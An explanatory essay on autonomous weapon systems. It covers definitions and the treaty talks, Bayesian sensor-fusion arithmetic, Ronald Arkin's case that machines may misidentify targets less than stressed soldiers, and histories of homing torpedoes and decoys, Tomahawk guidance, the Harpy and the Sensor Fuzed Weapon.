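# Autonomous weapons and the claim that machines read sensors better than people under stress

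## What these weapons are, and the argument that machines read sensors better

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it knows in general terms what it will attack, because people set those limits in advance, but may not know which object it will hit or when. These weapons are popularly called "killer robots", which is slightly misleading because most of them look like missiles, gun turrets or small aircraft. Not every military drone is autonomous. Anews, a Turkish news site, points out in a November 2026 explainer that a remotely flown drone can leave every decision about force to its operator, and that an autonomous weapon may contain no artificial intelligence.

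Weapons have had some autonomy since at least 1943, when the German navy had a torpedo that steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. By 2015, at least 30 countries had, in service or in development, defensive systems that could fire on incoming missiles or rockets by themselves while a crew supervised (Scharre and Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2015). The current debate is about how much further to go, and much of it concerns mistakes. An attacker who mistakes an airliner for a fighter jet cannot properly meet the duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

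People make such mistakes, especially when they are frightened or have too much to watch at once. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines may one day avoid them better than soldiers do, and that this prospect justifies building machines that can use lethal force on their own. Whether he is right depends largely on what sensors pick up and how software or a tired officer classifies the readings.

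### The steps of an attack

An attack on a ship, aircraft or vehicle has about six steps, and a machine can take over any one of them while people do the rest.

The system first *detects* an object when a radar echo, a patch of heat or a sound stands out from the background. It then *tracks* the object by joining successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, course and speed. At this point the operator sees a moving dot that has not yet been identified.

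To *identify* it, a person or a program compares the readings with what is known about friends, enemies and bystanders. The evidence includes the object's behaviour, such as its height and speed, and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. A weapon that identifies targets for itself needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that its makers or users have programmed it to treat as a target. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) trace the matching software back to the 1970s and report that its performance still fell off quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather.

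Then someone or something has to *decide* whether to attack this object and, if so, *fire*. A guided weapon then *homes in* using its seeker, the sensor and processor inside it that find the target and steer towards it. Some seekers lock on before launch. Others switch on only after the weapon has flown to a given point, then look for anything that fits their parameters.

Scharre and Horowitz split the sequence more finely, with separate entries for ranking targets, aiming, timing the shot and setting off the warhead. They split it because calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until one names the task. A toaster and a landmine both use very simple switches and run without human help once set, but they do different jobs.

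Their example of a modern air battle shows how mixed the division of labour already is. A fighter pilot attacks an aircraft too far away to see, which a computer has identified, mostly from radar. The pilot has no picture of the aircraft and works from the computer's label, the altitude and airspeed, the IFF response and a general sense of what is happening in that part of the sky. The pilot decides to attack and launches a missile, which may not lock on until well into its flight. The pilot therefore has to choose the moment and direction of launch so that only the intended aircraft is in front of the seeker when it switches on. Machines detect, track, largely identify and home in on the target, while the pilot makes the decision to attack based on what the machines display.

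### In, on and out of the loop

Three stock phrases describe a person's role in choosing specific targets. A weapon can be highly automated in other respects without changing which phrase applies.

When a human is *in the loop*, a person chooses the specific target or group of targets, and the machine carries out the attack. A fighter pilot who launches a missile is in the loop, even though the pilot may be unable to call it back.

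With a human *on the loop*, the machine picks the targets, and the person watching can only halt its attacks. Militaries have used this arrangement mainly to defend ships, bases and vehicles against missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz note that the crew may be unable to stop a mistaken attack before it happens, though they can prevent the next one.

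With a human *out of the loop*, a person can neither choose the specific targets nor stop the attacks. The usual example is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Only the kind that finds its own target puts the person out of the loop. Israel's Harpy does this by searching for enemy radars and diving into one that meets its criteria. The American HARM missile also destroys radars, and its seeker may be just as advanced. But by Scharre and Horowitz's figures, the HARM is in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless somebody fires it at a radar already known to be there. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so it can search for a target after launch. Time in the air and the size of the area therefore change what the person has decided, even when the electronics are similar.

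Decision-support systems, a growing class of software, propose or rank targets but do not fire weapons. They leave approval to a person, and the value of that approval depends on whether the person checks the system's proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt, can reduce the approval to a formality.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

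Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy broadly as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, using its sensors and programming to interact with its surroundings. Turning that into a definition of an autonomous weapon has proved much harder.

Under the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This includes supervised systems as well as those that nobody can stop. Scharre and Horowitz thought the definition left a loophole, because a critic could say that a homing missile's seeker "selects" its target. On that reading, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and there is little new to discuss. Scharre and Horowitz instead proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one *intended* to attack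 targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". Their definition applies the word "decide" only to people, which avoids a debate about machine minds.

States have no binding definition of autonomous weapons, though they are closer to a common one than they were. Their talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2025 the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems was working from a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This included systems for which a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. The word "lethal" was disputed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports the objection that death is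 an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The December draft kept the word and added that a system remains covered even when someone uses it in a way that kills nobody.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on "the basic elements" for defining these weapons. The group's chair was more cautious. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of that day's meeting, he calls the text a "working characterization" that depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Scharre and Horowitz's definition, by contrast, depends on intention. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode that its crew seldom uses would seem to meet a test of capability but might well not meet a test of intended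 use.

The chair comes close to their view on another point. He says that people planning an attack have determined a specific group of targets if they have picked out a particular enemy formation, but that if they have named only a class of objects and left the machine to find members of it, the system is still one of the weapons the text describes. At the same meeting, Turkey put on record that it regards the wording as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. The treaty's review conference in November 2026 then extended the talks for two years, and the legal form of any eventual instrument is still open.

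### Combining sensors

None of the definitions above addresses whether the machine identifies targets correctly. It can raise a false alarm by classifying a harmless object as a target, or miss a real target by failing to recognise it. Making a sensor more sensitive generally reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a single figure for "accuracy" does not show how often each error occurs.

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. An example with invented figures shows why engineers want it and how it can fail. Suppose that one approaching track in 100 is hostile, and that a single sensor flags 90% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones. If that sensor raises an alarm, the probability that the track is hostile is about 15%.

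A track that the sensor flags has about a 15% chance of being hostile, though most people guess something near 90%. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the sensor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless tracks, which is 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right. The sensor is decent, but harmless tracks are so much more common that even a 5% error rate on them produces more false alarms than true ones.

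The same sum is quicker in odds. Before the alarm the odds are 1 to 99 that the track is hostile. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a hostile track as from a harmless one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18:

odds after one alarm = (1/99) × 18 ≈ 0.18, a probability of about 15%

odds after two alarms = (1/99) × 18 × 18 ≈ 3.3, a probability of about 77%

In the second line, another sensor of equal quality has also raised an alarm, and the two sensors are independent. This means that, given what the object really is, an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. A radar and a heat-sensing camera may come close to this, since different things cause their errors. If the second sensor raises no alarm, the probability drops to about 2%, so the operator learns a lot either way.

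Now suppose that the second alarm only repeats the first, as when two consoles show the same radar's output or a second officer reads the label that a first officer typed in. The second alarm then follows the first whether the track is hostile or harmless, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 15%. Real sensors tend to fall between these extremes. If the second sensor were independent on hostile tracks but also gave a false alarm on half of the harmless tracks that had set off the first, two alarms would put the probability at about 25%. Anyone who assumed the sensors were fully independent would put it at 77%.

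Fusion also needs a rule for what to do when sensors disagree, and with two sensors the choice of rule trades missed hostile tracks against false alarms. Suppose the system treats a track as hostile only when both independent sensors raise an alarm. Its false alarms fall from 495 to about 25, but it misses 19 of the 100 hostile tracks instead of 10. If one alarm is enough, it misses just 1 but raises about 965 false alarms. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, both errors fall below the single-sensor level, to about 3 misses and 72 false alarms. This improvement is central to the technical case for machines, which can poll many sensors and do these calculations continuously.

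The 1 in 100 in the example does not come from a sensor. If half the approaching tracks were hostile instead, a single alarm from the same sensor would mean a probability of about 95% that the track was hostile. So a crew convinced that it is under attack, or a program set up on that assumption, can draw a badly wrong conclusion from a sound reading. The calculation also requires that the readings belong to the same object, which in crowded airspace the system has to work out first.

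### Arkin's argument

Arkin's paper offers six reasons why robots might come to behave better in battle than soldiers do. He lists them side by side, as separate advantages. The ones that concern reading sensors can be rearranged as a chain:

1. Stress and overload make people misread their sensors.
2. Machine sensors will detect more than people can.
3. Machines combine more readings, from more sources, faster.
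4. Machines need not feel fear, fixate on one explanation or protect themselves.
5. So machines will misidentify fewer targets than people do.
6. So people may give machines the decision to fire.

For the claim about stress (premise 1), Arkin cites the belief that scenario fulfilment, the habit of reading new information to fit what one already expects, contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. For the claim about detection (premise 2), he points to "eventual" sensors, including radars that see through walls and instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground. For the claim about speed (premise 3), he relies on the military networks that the Pentagon was then building to combine data from remote sensors and intelligence, including reports from human sources. This third claim is about fusion, and the arithmetic above shows how much fusion can help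 if the sources are independent.

Premise 4 combines three items on Arkin's list. A robot's designers can leave out fear and anger, and its software need not stick to an early guess. The third item, self-protection, would matter even to a perfectly calm soldier. The track with one alarm against it has a 15% chance of being hostile, and a soldier who waits for a second reading may die before it comes. If he counts his own death as nine times as bad as killing a stranger by mistake, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a hostile exceeds 10%. So he fires, and 85 times in 100 he has shot at something harmless. A robot that its commander is willing to lose can wait, so it doesn't need what Arkin calls the "shoot first, ask-questions later" approach. The second reading will raise the chance of a hostile to 77% or lower it to 2%, and the robot will hit far fewer harmless objects.

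The step to fewer misidentifications (5) depends on a further, unstated assumption that machines will not make enough errors of kinds people seldom make to cancel the gain. The step from there to handing over the decision (6) is different because it moves from a fact about error rates to a conclusion about what is permissible. Some critics reject that step on moral grounds, whatever the error rates are.

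Arkin is concerned with cruelty as well as accuracy, and much of his paper deals with it. He cites a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, published in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq reported having mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. He also hopes that robots working beside soldiers would record and report abuses, which might restrain people. A machine that never takes revenge could be an improvement on some soldiers even if it saw no better than they do. This argument is separate from the one about sensors, and evidence for either does little to support the other.

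Arkin presented the whole case as a forecast. He wrote that better performance "may be anticipated, despite the current state of the art", although elsewhere in the same paper he says he is convinced that machines can behave more ethically than human soldiers can. He called his laboratory's work very preliminary. He listed, among the "daunting problems remaining", software that could discriminate between targets better than existing programs, above all between combatants and noncombatants, so the ability premise 5 relies on did not yet exist. The same list includes putting the laws of war into a form a machine can reason with and deciding who is responsible for what the machine does.

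Five years later, Arkin (2015) repeated these reasons but set tighter limits. He wanted such weapons used only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and only in high-intensity wars between states. He excluded counterinsurgency, where a machine is more likely to encounter civilians. The weapons would work alongside soldiers, and people would be able to override them while they ran. He described the goal as a matter for medium- to long-term research. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers reached that goal, and said he was not averse to a ban if they could not.

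## Homing torpedoes and cruise missiles, 1943 to the present

Weapons that steered by their own sensors were sinking ships 67 years before Arkin published his argument. They could not panic, which is one of the advantages he claims for machines, but they could barely tell one ship from another. They were usable because a person normally picked the target first. Later missiles fly much further, and some search for a target after launch, so the machine does far more of the identifying.

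### The Zaunkönig and Fido torpedoes

The Zaunkönig ("wren") was a German torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. U-boats used it mainly against Allied convoy escorts, which were small, quick to turn and hard to hit with an ordinary torpedo. The crew chose a ship and aimed the torpedo to intercept it. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two hydrophones, or underwater microphones. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of the US Navy's post-war study of the submarine war, gives the distance as 500 metres, a figure from a firing table that the Allies recovered from a scuttled U-boat. The straight run helped keep the torpedo from homing on the U-boat that had fired it.

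The hydrophones pointed slightly to the left and right of the nose. When the sound on one side was louder by two or three decibels, the rudder went hard over to that side and stayed there until the other side became louder. This made the torpedo weave its way to the propellers. The crew could set the torpedo before firing so that, if it lost the sound, it would either keep circling, which suited a shot from ahead of the ship, or return to its original course, which suited a shot from behind.

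The mechanism's target profile was a loud enough noise in the right range of pitch, with nothing to identify the source as a ship. A fast ship fitted the profile better than a slow one because propellers get noisier with speed. A ship could draw the torpedo from about five times as far away at 15 knots as at 7. The actual distances were uncertain. *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a wartime Allied intelligence summary, estimated about 300 yards for an escort doing 15 knots. The figure was over 600 yards in American trials with captured torpedoes and, on one run, about 1,500.

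U-boats first used the Zaunkönig acoustic torpedo in strength on 20–22 September 1943, against the North Atlantic convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. The Germans claimed in a later war order that they had sunk 12 escorts. The Allies had lost six merchant ships and three escorts, at least two of the escorts to acoustic torpedoes.

Part of the explanation, according to the enthusiast site Uboataces, is that a U-boat had to dive deep after firing, so its crew could not confirm a hit and often mistook a premature explosion for one. According to the Allied intelligence summary, a Zaunkönig might explode without hitting anything if it was in a ship's wake, in rough water or near a depth charge, or as it sank at the end of its run. An explosion was therefore fairly weak evidence of a hit, just as one alarm is weak evidence of a hostile aircraft. Crews who expected hits counted them anyway, which resembles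 scenario fulfilment, although a crew hiding in deep water had little else to go on. Karl Dönitz, the admiral in command, did not begin to doubt the torpedo's results until the spring of 1944.

By the end of the war in Europe, Allied analysts had attributed 51 probable hits to the Zaunkönig, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships and 19 on merchant vessels. Only 44% of the hits on anti-submarine ships sank them, compared with 84% of hits by other torpedoes, probably because a torpedo homing on propellers tends to strike near the stern, where the crew can often contain the damage. Later estimates are higher, at about 77 successes from 650 to 700 torpedoes fired, which still means that nearly nine in ten failed. These totals don't separate the torpedoes that decoys drew away from those that broke down.

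The Americans also had a homing torpedo, the Mark 24 or "Fido", which aircraft dropped on submerged submarines. The Naval Submarine League traces it to a secret project the US Navy brought to Harvard early in 1942. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy's Use of Torpedoes* credits Fido with sinking about 15% of enemy submarines from 1943 to the end of the war. That is a large share for one new weapon, but we can't tell how often Fido missed without knowing how many were dropped.

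Like the Zaunkönig, Fido could not tell friend from enemy, so its users had to keep friendly vessels out of its way. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes these precautions. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft had a switch that turned off homing above a preset depth, such as 40 feet, which put the hulls of friendly ships out of reach. This also protected enemy submarines near the surface, so the designers accepted some missed targets in return for fewer attacks on friendly ships. Torpedoes that submarines fired at escorts had a switch that turned off homing below a preset depth, to protect the submarine that fired them. Allied aircraft also did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. Even so, a homing torpedo chased the British aircraft carrier HMS Biter.

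### Noise decoys

The Allies' main defense against the Zaunkönig was to draw it away from the ship with a louder noise. By the end of 1943, escorts had equipment for towing one or two noisemakers about 200 yards behind them. The navies adapted the noisemaker from minesweeping gear. It had parallel steel bars or pipes that knocked together as water rushed between them. One improved American model was 20 to 25 decibels louder than an average destroyer escort, or roughly 100 to 300 times the sound power.

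The British preferred to tow two noisemakers and the Americans one, because they disagreed about how well the torpedo picked up sounds from behind. Once a torpedo passes over a single noisemaker, the noisemaker is behind it and the ship is ahead. If its hydrophones pick up almost no sound from behind, the torpedo then steers toward the ship's quieter propellers and hits the ship. With two noisemakers side by side, a torpedo that passes over one can still pick up the other off to its side.

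In June 1944 the US Navy captured a submarine, U-505, with two Zaunkönigs aboard. Measurements showed that their hydrophones were less sensitive to sound from behind than the Americans had expected, so relying on a single decoy now seemed risky in theory. But when the Navy tested the torpedoes at sea in 20 runs that October, single decoys protected ships well, except when a torpedo came from almost straight ahead and struck the ship on its way to the decoy. None of the torpedoes passed directly over a decoy, because they weaved too widely behind it.

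Analysts discovered only after the war that the decoy worked partly because of a quirk in the German electronics, which the decoy's designers had known nothing about. The clatter was so strong that it upset the circuit comparing sound from the left and right. The circuit then moved the rudder only when the difference exceeded 12 decibels, instead of two or three. The torpedo therefore kept turning until the decoy was far off to one side, and then swung back just as far.

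The decoys' effectiveness in combat is harder to establish. Only seven of the 51 probable hits were on ships towing one, but Allied analysts had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed, so they could not calculate a success rate. The decoys also interfered with the escort's own sonar, warned the U-boat that a ship was near and made the ship less manoeuvrable. Hits continued at a low rate until the last months of the war. But German commanders reportedly had orders not to fire a Zaunkönig near a noisemaker unless the U-boat was almost in the ship's wake. If they obeyed, the decoys prevented some attacks that would not appear in any record of hits and misses.

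This affects the calculations in the previous section, which used a hypothetical sensor that raised false alarms on 5% of harmless tracks. That rate applies to objects that nobody built to set the sensor off. An enemy who knows what a sensor responds to can build something harmless that sets it off nearly every time, and the torpedo's lack of fear didn't stop a pair of banging pipes from fooling it. More hydrophones of the same kind would have helped little, since they would all have picked up the same noise. A sensor that responded to something else, such as the shape of a hull, might have helped. Scharre and Horowitz describe a constant race since then between new countermeasures and better seekers, some of which combine several ways of sensing.

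### How a land-attack Tomahawk finds its way

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead, which the US Navy declared ready for service in 1983. For the land-attack versions, people choose a point on the map beforehand, and the guidance system steers the missile to it without looking for a target.

An inertial navigator estimates the missile's position by adding up its movements since launch. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. Terrain contour matching corrects it over selected stretches of the route. A radar altimeter measures the distance to the ground, and the computer subtracts that from the missile's altitude to get the height of the ground at each point. It then searches its stored map for the strip that best fits those heights.

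Suppose the missile measures five heights and the computer compares them with two strips of map. The figures are invented and in metres.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured heights | 120 | 135 | 150 | 140 | 125 | |
| Map strip A | 121 | 133 | 151 | 142 | 123 | 1.6 |
| Map strip B | 140 | 120 | 130 | 155 | 135 | 16 |

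For strip A, the differences are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2 metres, an average of 1.6. For strip B, the average is 16. The computer therefore treats strip A as the missile's position and corrects its course from there. A real system compares many more strips in the same way.

The method needs uneven ground, so it is useless over the sea. Over a flat desert, the two averages might be 0.6 and 1.0 metres, and an error of one metre in two of the five readings could reverse their order. Haystead (1992) reported in *Autonomous Weapons*, a trade-magazine article, that the Navy was adding satellite navigation partly for this reason.

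Terrain matching brings the missile to within about 80 metres of its target, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles. This figure is the "circular error probable", the radius within which half of the missiles should land. That was accurate enough for the nuclear version, but a 450-kilogram conventional warhead has to land closer. Conventional Tomahawks therefore also use scene matching, which Haystead says takes over for the last seven or eight miles. A camera photographs the ground below, and the computer compares these pictures with stored ones of the same ground and corrects the course for any mismatch in position. This reduces the error to about 10 metres.

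Both methods only establish where the missile is. A person decides before launch whether the building at the end of the route is a command post or a school, and the missile cannot check that decision. The US Navy fired 288 Tomahawks at Iraqi targets in 1991, with a reported hit rate of 85%. A missile that struck the building its planners chose would presumably count as a hit even if they had chosen the wrong one.

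The situation at the target can also change during the flight. At its published speed of 880 kilometres an hour, an early conventional Tomahawk would take about 85 minutes to cover its full range of 1,250 kilometres. If the soldiers left the building after launch and a family moved in, the missile would still fly to the building. Haystead noted that such a weapon could do very little if its target moved.

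One response would have been to have the missile recognise its target on arrival. When Haystead was writing, the Navy was considering both this and a data link that would send the missile's identification data to a pilot or a ship, so that a person could change the target or correct the aim. The Navy cancelled an ambitious version of the programme in 1996 because of its cost. The cheaper missile that entered service in 2004 can circle an area while sending back television pictures, and an operator can redirect it by satellite. It has more electronics than its predecessors and leaves more of the decision to a person. Scharre and Horowitz think this has been true of guided weapons generally, since accuracy lets people attack one building where they might once have bombed a whole district.

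### Missiles that search for a target

A fixed destination is of little use against a ship, which will have moved by the time the missile arrives. So in the 1980s the US Navy also had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which looked much like the land-attack versions but used radar to find its target. The crew launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship. The missile began its search some way short of the ship's expected position, sweeping from side to side. One receiver picked up radar transmissions from enemy ships, and the missile's own radar locked on to a ship once it found one. The missile then flew in just above the waves.

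According to published figures, the missile had a range of 460 kilometres, which it would cover in about 31 minutes. In that time a ship doing 30 knots can travel 29 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres. If three merchant ships were in the same circle, the missile was equally likely to come across any of the four ships first, and its radar could not tell them apart, it would have a one in four chance of attacking the right one. Picking up the warship's radar transmissions would improve those odds considerably, but a captain who expected an attack could switch the radar off.

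A Zaunkönig also turned towards whatever its sensors picked up, but it ran only a few kilometres and its crew had usually just located the ship, so the torpedo was correcting their aim. When an anti-ship Tomahawk was fired at long range, the crew's choice of ship could be half an hour old, and the missile's search largely determined which ship it hit. The distinction between homing on a chosen target and searching for one therefore depends partly on how old the crew's information is.

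The Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk in the early 1990s. Neither the directory of American missiles nor Scharre and Horowitz explain why. Given the sums above, doubts about identifying ships at long range are an obvious possible reason, and a captain who would have to answer for a sunken tanker had good reason to hesitate to fire. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 would also explain the timing, because it removed the US Navy's most likely opponent at sea. Without evidence from the Navy's own deliberations, there is no good way to tell how much each reason mattered.

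The Navy has since returned to the idea with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, a version of the current Block V missile that has a seeker for attacking moving ships. The seeker's details are not public, so outsiders can't tell how widely it searches or how it distinguishes a warship from a freighter. Block V also has better communications for changing the target in flight, which could make the identification problem much smaller. If the missile received a fresh position ten minutes before arrival, a ship at 30 knots could move at most about 9 kilometres in that time. The circle would have about a tenth of the area and would probably contain fewer bystanders.

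American researchers in the early 1990s wanted missiles that could search on land as well. Haystead described Thirsty Sabre, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to develop a cruise missile that could search several square kilometres, possibly for more than an hour, and look at an object from several angles before attacking. One contractor's design used an infrared camera to find warm shapes and a laser radar to measure their outlines. The two sensors have different weaknesses. A sun-warmed rock, for example, may look like an engine to the camera but not have the outline of a tank. The missile was also meant to circle and look again, which resembles the patience that Arkin later hoped for in robots. Haystead was less comfortable with the prospect, and suggested that a target's survival might one day depend on whether an imaging sensor could recognise a white flag.

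No such cruise missile had reached American forces by 2015. Scharre and Horowitz report that the United States never deployed two other American weapons meant to search an area, one for tanks and one for radars. Since then, submunitions that pick out vehicles and camera-guided drones have made searching over land much less unusual. But in 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find only one loitering munition in service anywhere, the Israeli Harpy, which Israel had sold to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

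The Harpy's designers had an easier problem than those of the anti-ship Tomahawk because the Harpy searches only for radars. A merchant ship and a warship can return similar radar echoes, whereas few civilian objects transmit signals like those of an air-defence radar. If its criteria are strict, the Harpy should therefore raise relatively few false alarms. It can easily miss targets, though, because it cannot detect a radar that has stopped transmitting.

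Even a perfect reading of a radar's signal would leave out much of what an attacker needs to know. The signal does not show whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a crowded market, which international humanitarian law requires an attacker to consider. The person who launches a Harpy can account for this only in advance, by choosing an area where civilians are unlikely to be near a radar, and has to hope that this is still true two hours later.

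### The dispute over the label

People have disagreed for decades about which of these weapons are autonomous. Haystead called the Tomahawk one of the most truly autonomous systems in the American arsenal, but wrote in the same article that weapons then in service showed little true autonomy because they only followed a signal or flew to a set point. Both statements make sense, since the missile flies by itself for an hour or more but does not choose its target.

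Scharre and Horowitz define autonomous weapons in a way that excludes the Zaunkönig and the land-attack Tomahawk, because a person has decided what they will attack. They point out that U-boat crews did not fire torpedoes into the open ocean to look for ships, since that would have wasted the torpedo. They count the Harpy and the anti-ship Tomahawk as autonomous. The anti-ship Tomahawk's classification is less clear-cut, because it depends on how the crew used the missile. One fired at a particular enemy cruiser whose position the crew knew fairly well did roughly what a homing torpedo does over a longer distance, while one fired towards an area where enemy ships were likely to be did what the Harpy does.

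Other writers would define autonomous weapons to include homing weapons too. The works that Scharre and Horowitz cite on this dispute include the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's article *The Killer Robots Are Here*. Scharre and Horowitz object that so broad a definition misses what is new, and they worry that a ban based on it could outlaw precise weapons that have reduced civilian casualties.

That worry about a ban is reasonable, but it does not settle how to classify a weapon that people can use in more than one way. The anti-ship Tomahawk's label could change from one launch to the next under a test of intended use, even with the same hardware. The Geneva expert group's test of capability would seem to cover any missile that can search for any member of a class of ships, even if its crews always fired it at a ship they had just located. The Harpy meets both definitions, while the land-attack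 Tomahawk meets neither, at least when a person has fixed its destination.

An encapsulated torpedo mine is a capsule that sits underwater and releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. In 2015, Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2, and the United States had retired its own. The torpedo may be no more sophisticated than one a submarine crew would fire at a ship they had chosen, but nobody chooses the ship that sets off the mine, and the people who laid it may be hundreds of miles away when it fires. Scharre and Horowitz therefore regard it as closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine.

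## The Sensor Fuzed Weapon and other submunitions that pick out a vehicle

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American bomb for stopping columns of tanks. It releases 40 smaller weapons, called submunitions, each of which fires only at a vehicle beneath it. The bomb attacks an area in seconds, and that area is nearly 50,000 times smaller than the 2,650 square kilometres of sea that a long-range anti-ship Tomahawk might have had to search for one ship. The US Air Force wanted the bomb for a war in Europe against the Warsaw Pact. GAO's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon*, a 1991 report by the auditors of the US Congress, gives the aim as delaying an enemy's second wave and its supplies for several hours.

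The basic bomb is the CBU-97. The CBU-105 adds a tail kit that corrects for wind, so aircraft can drop it accurately from high altitude.

### From one bomb to forty warheads

The bomb opens above the target area and releases ten canisters, which hang from parachutes. About 30 metres up, a rocket stops each canister's fall and spins it, and the canister flings out four warheads shaped like hockey pucks, which Textron, the manufacturer, calls "skeets". Each skeet spins as it flies, so its sensors sweep the ground. If the readings match the target profile, an explosive charge forms a metal plate into a slug and drives it through the vehicle's roof, where armour is thin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998), one bomb of the first type covers about 500 by 1,200 feet, or 5.6 hectares.

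A skeet that finds no match blows itself up eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) adds that if self-destruction fails, the battery dies within minutes of landing, which should leave the skeet inert.

The skeet cannot steer, so it goes where the canister threw it, and its electronics control only whether it fires. The Zaunkönig torpedo, by contrast, steered itself but left the choice of ship to the crew. Little is lost if a skeet holds fire, because it will destroy itself within seconds anyway. Its designers therefore never had to weigh a mistaken shot against its survival, which is the advantage Arkin claims for expendable robots. But the skeet cannot circle back for a second look, unlike Arkin's robot, which could wait and look again.

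A person chooses the area and the moment, and the skeet's electronics select the vehicle. The magazine describes three ways to choose the area. The pilot may find the column with the aircraft's own sensors or fly to a place that a radar aircraft has reported. An outside sensor can also send the location directly to the weapon, in which case the pilot never sees the target.

Under Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, a pilot who bombs a visible column of tanks is in the loop, because the pilot has chosen that group of vehicles. A pilot who bombs a stretch of road because tanks are probably on it has chosen only a place and a kind of object. In a low-level attack, at most about 17 seconds pass between the drop and the last shot, so what the pilot saw is still nearly up to date. The risk that a bus turns onto the road in those seconds is small compared with the risk that one was in the column all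 along.

### Heat and height

The first skeets had only an infrared sensor, which compared heat in two wavelength bands. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995) explains that these skeets recognised the heat of running vehicles. Such a sensor will tend to miss a tank whose engine has cooled, and an enemy can light fires to draw its shots, much as escort ships towed banging pipes to draw torpedoes.

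An improved version, which the Air Force approved for production in 2001, added a laser that measures distance. If a skeet is 30 metres up, the laser reads 30 metres over bare road and 27.5 over the roof of a tank, which shows that the tank is 2.5 metres tall. The laser can rule out a fire, which is hot but has no solid roof, and the heat sensor can rule out a cold shed. Heat and height readings mislead for different reasons, so their errors are fairly independent.

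The table shows some invented cases for a skeet that fires only when both readings match.

| Object below | Hot enough? | Right height? | Fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank with its engine running | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burning fuel on the road | Yes | No | No |
| Cold shed | No | Yes | No |
| Tank parked overnight | No | Yes | No |
| Bus with its engine running | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Running tank whose crew has surrendered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
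| Tank that another skeet has just disabled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is a miss, and the American designers wanted fewer misses. DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a 1998 report from the Pentagon's test office, says the new laser sensor would improve the weapon's aim and its performance against cooler targets and countermeasures. Presumably, once the laser has found something of the right height, a fainter patch of heat can be enough to justify firing. If so, some of the laser's benefit went into hitting more vehicles rather than sparing harmless objects.

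The Inspector General lists trucks and other support vehicles as secondary targets for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and the improved warhead throws out a ring of fragments to damage vehicles without armour. An army truck and a civilian one can be the same model. A skeet that hits the civilian truck may have measured everything correctly, because its makers included trucks in its target profile. Better sensors would not fix this unless they could detect some difference between the two. Limiting the profile to tanks would spare civilian trucks, but it would also spare the army's trucks.

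Jenzen-Jones reports that most existing weapons of this kind have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though newer models do better. The latest Russian submunition can also work with an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. That could protect Russian tanks but not a bus, which carries no military transponder.

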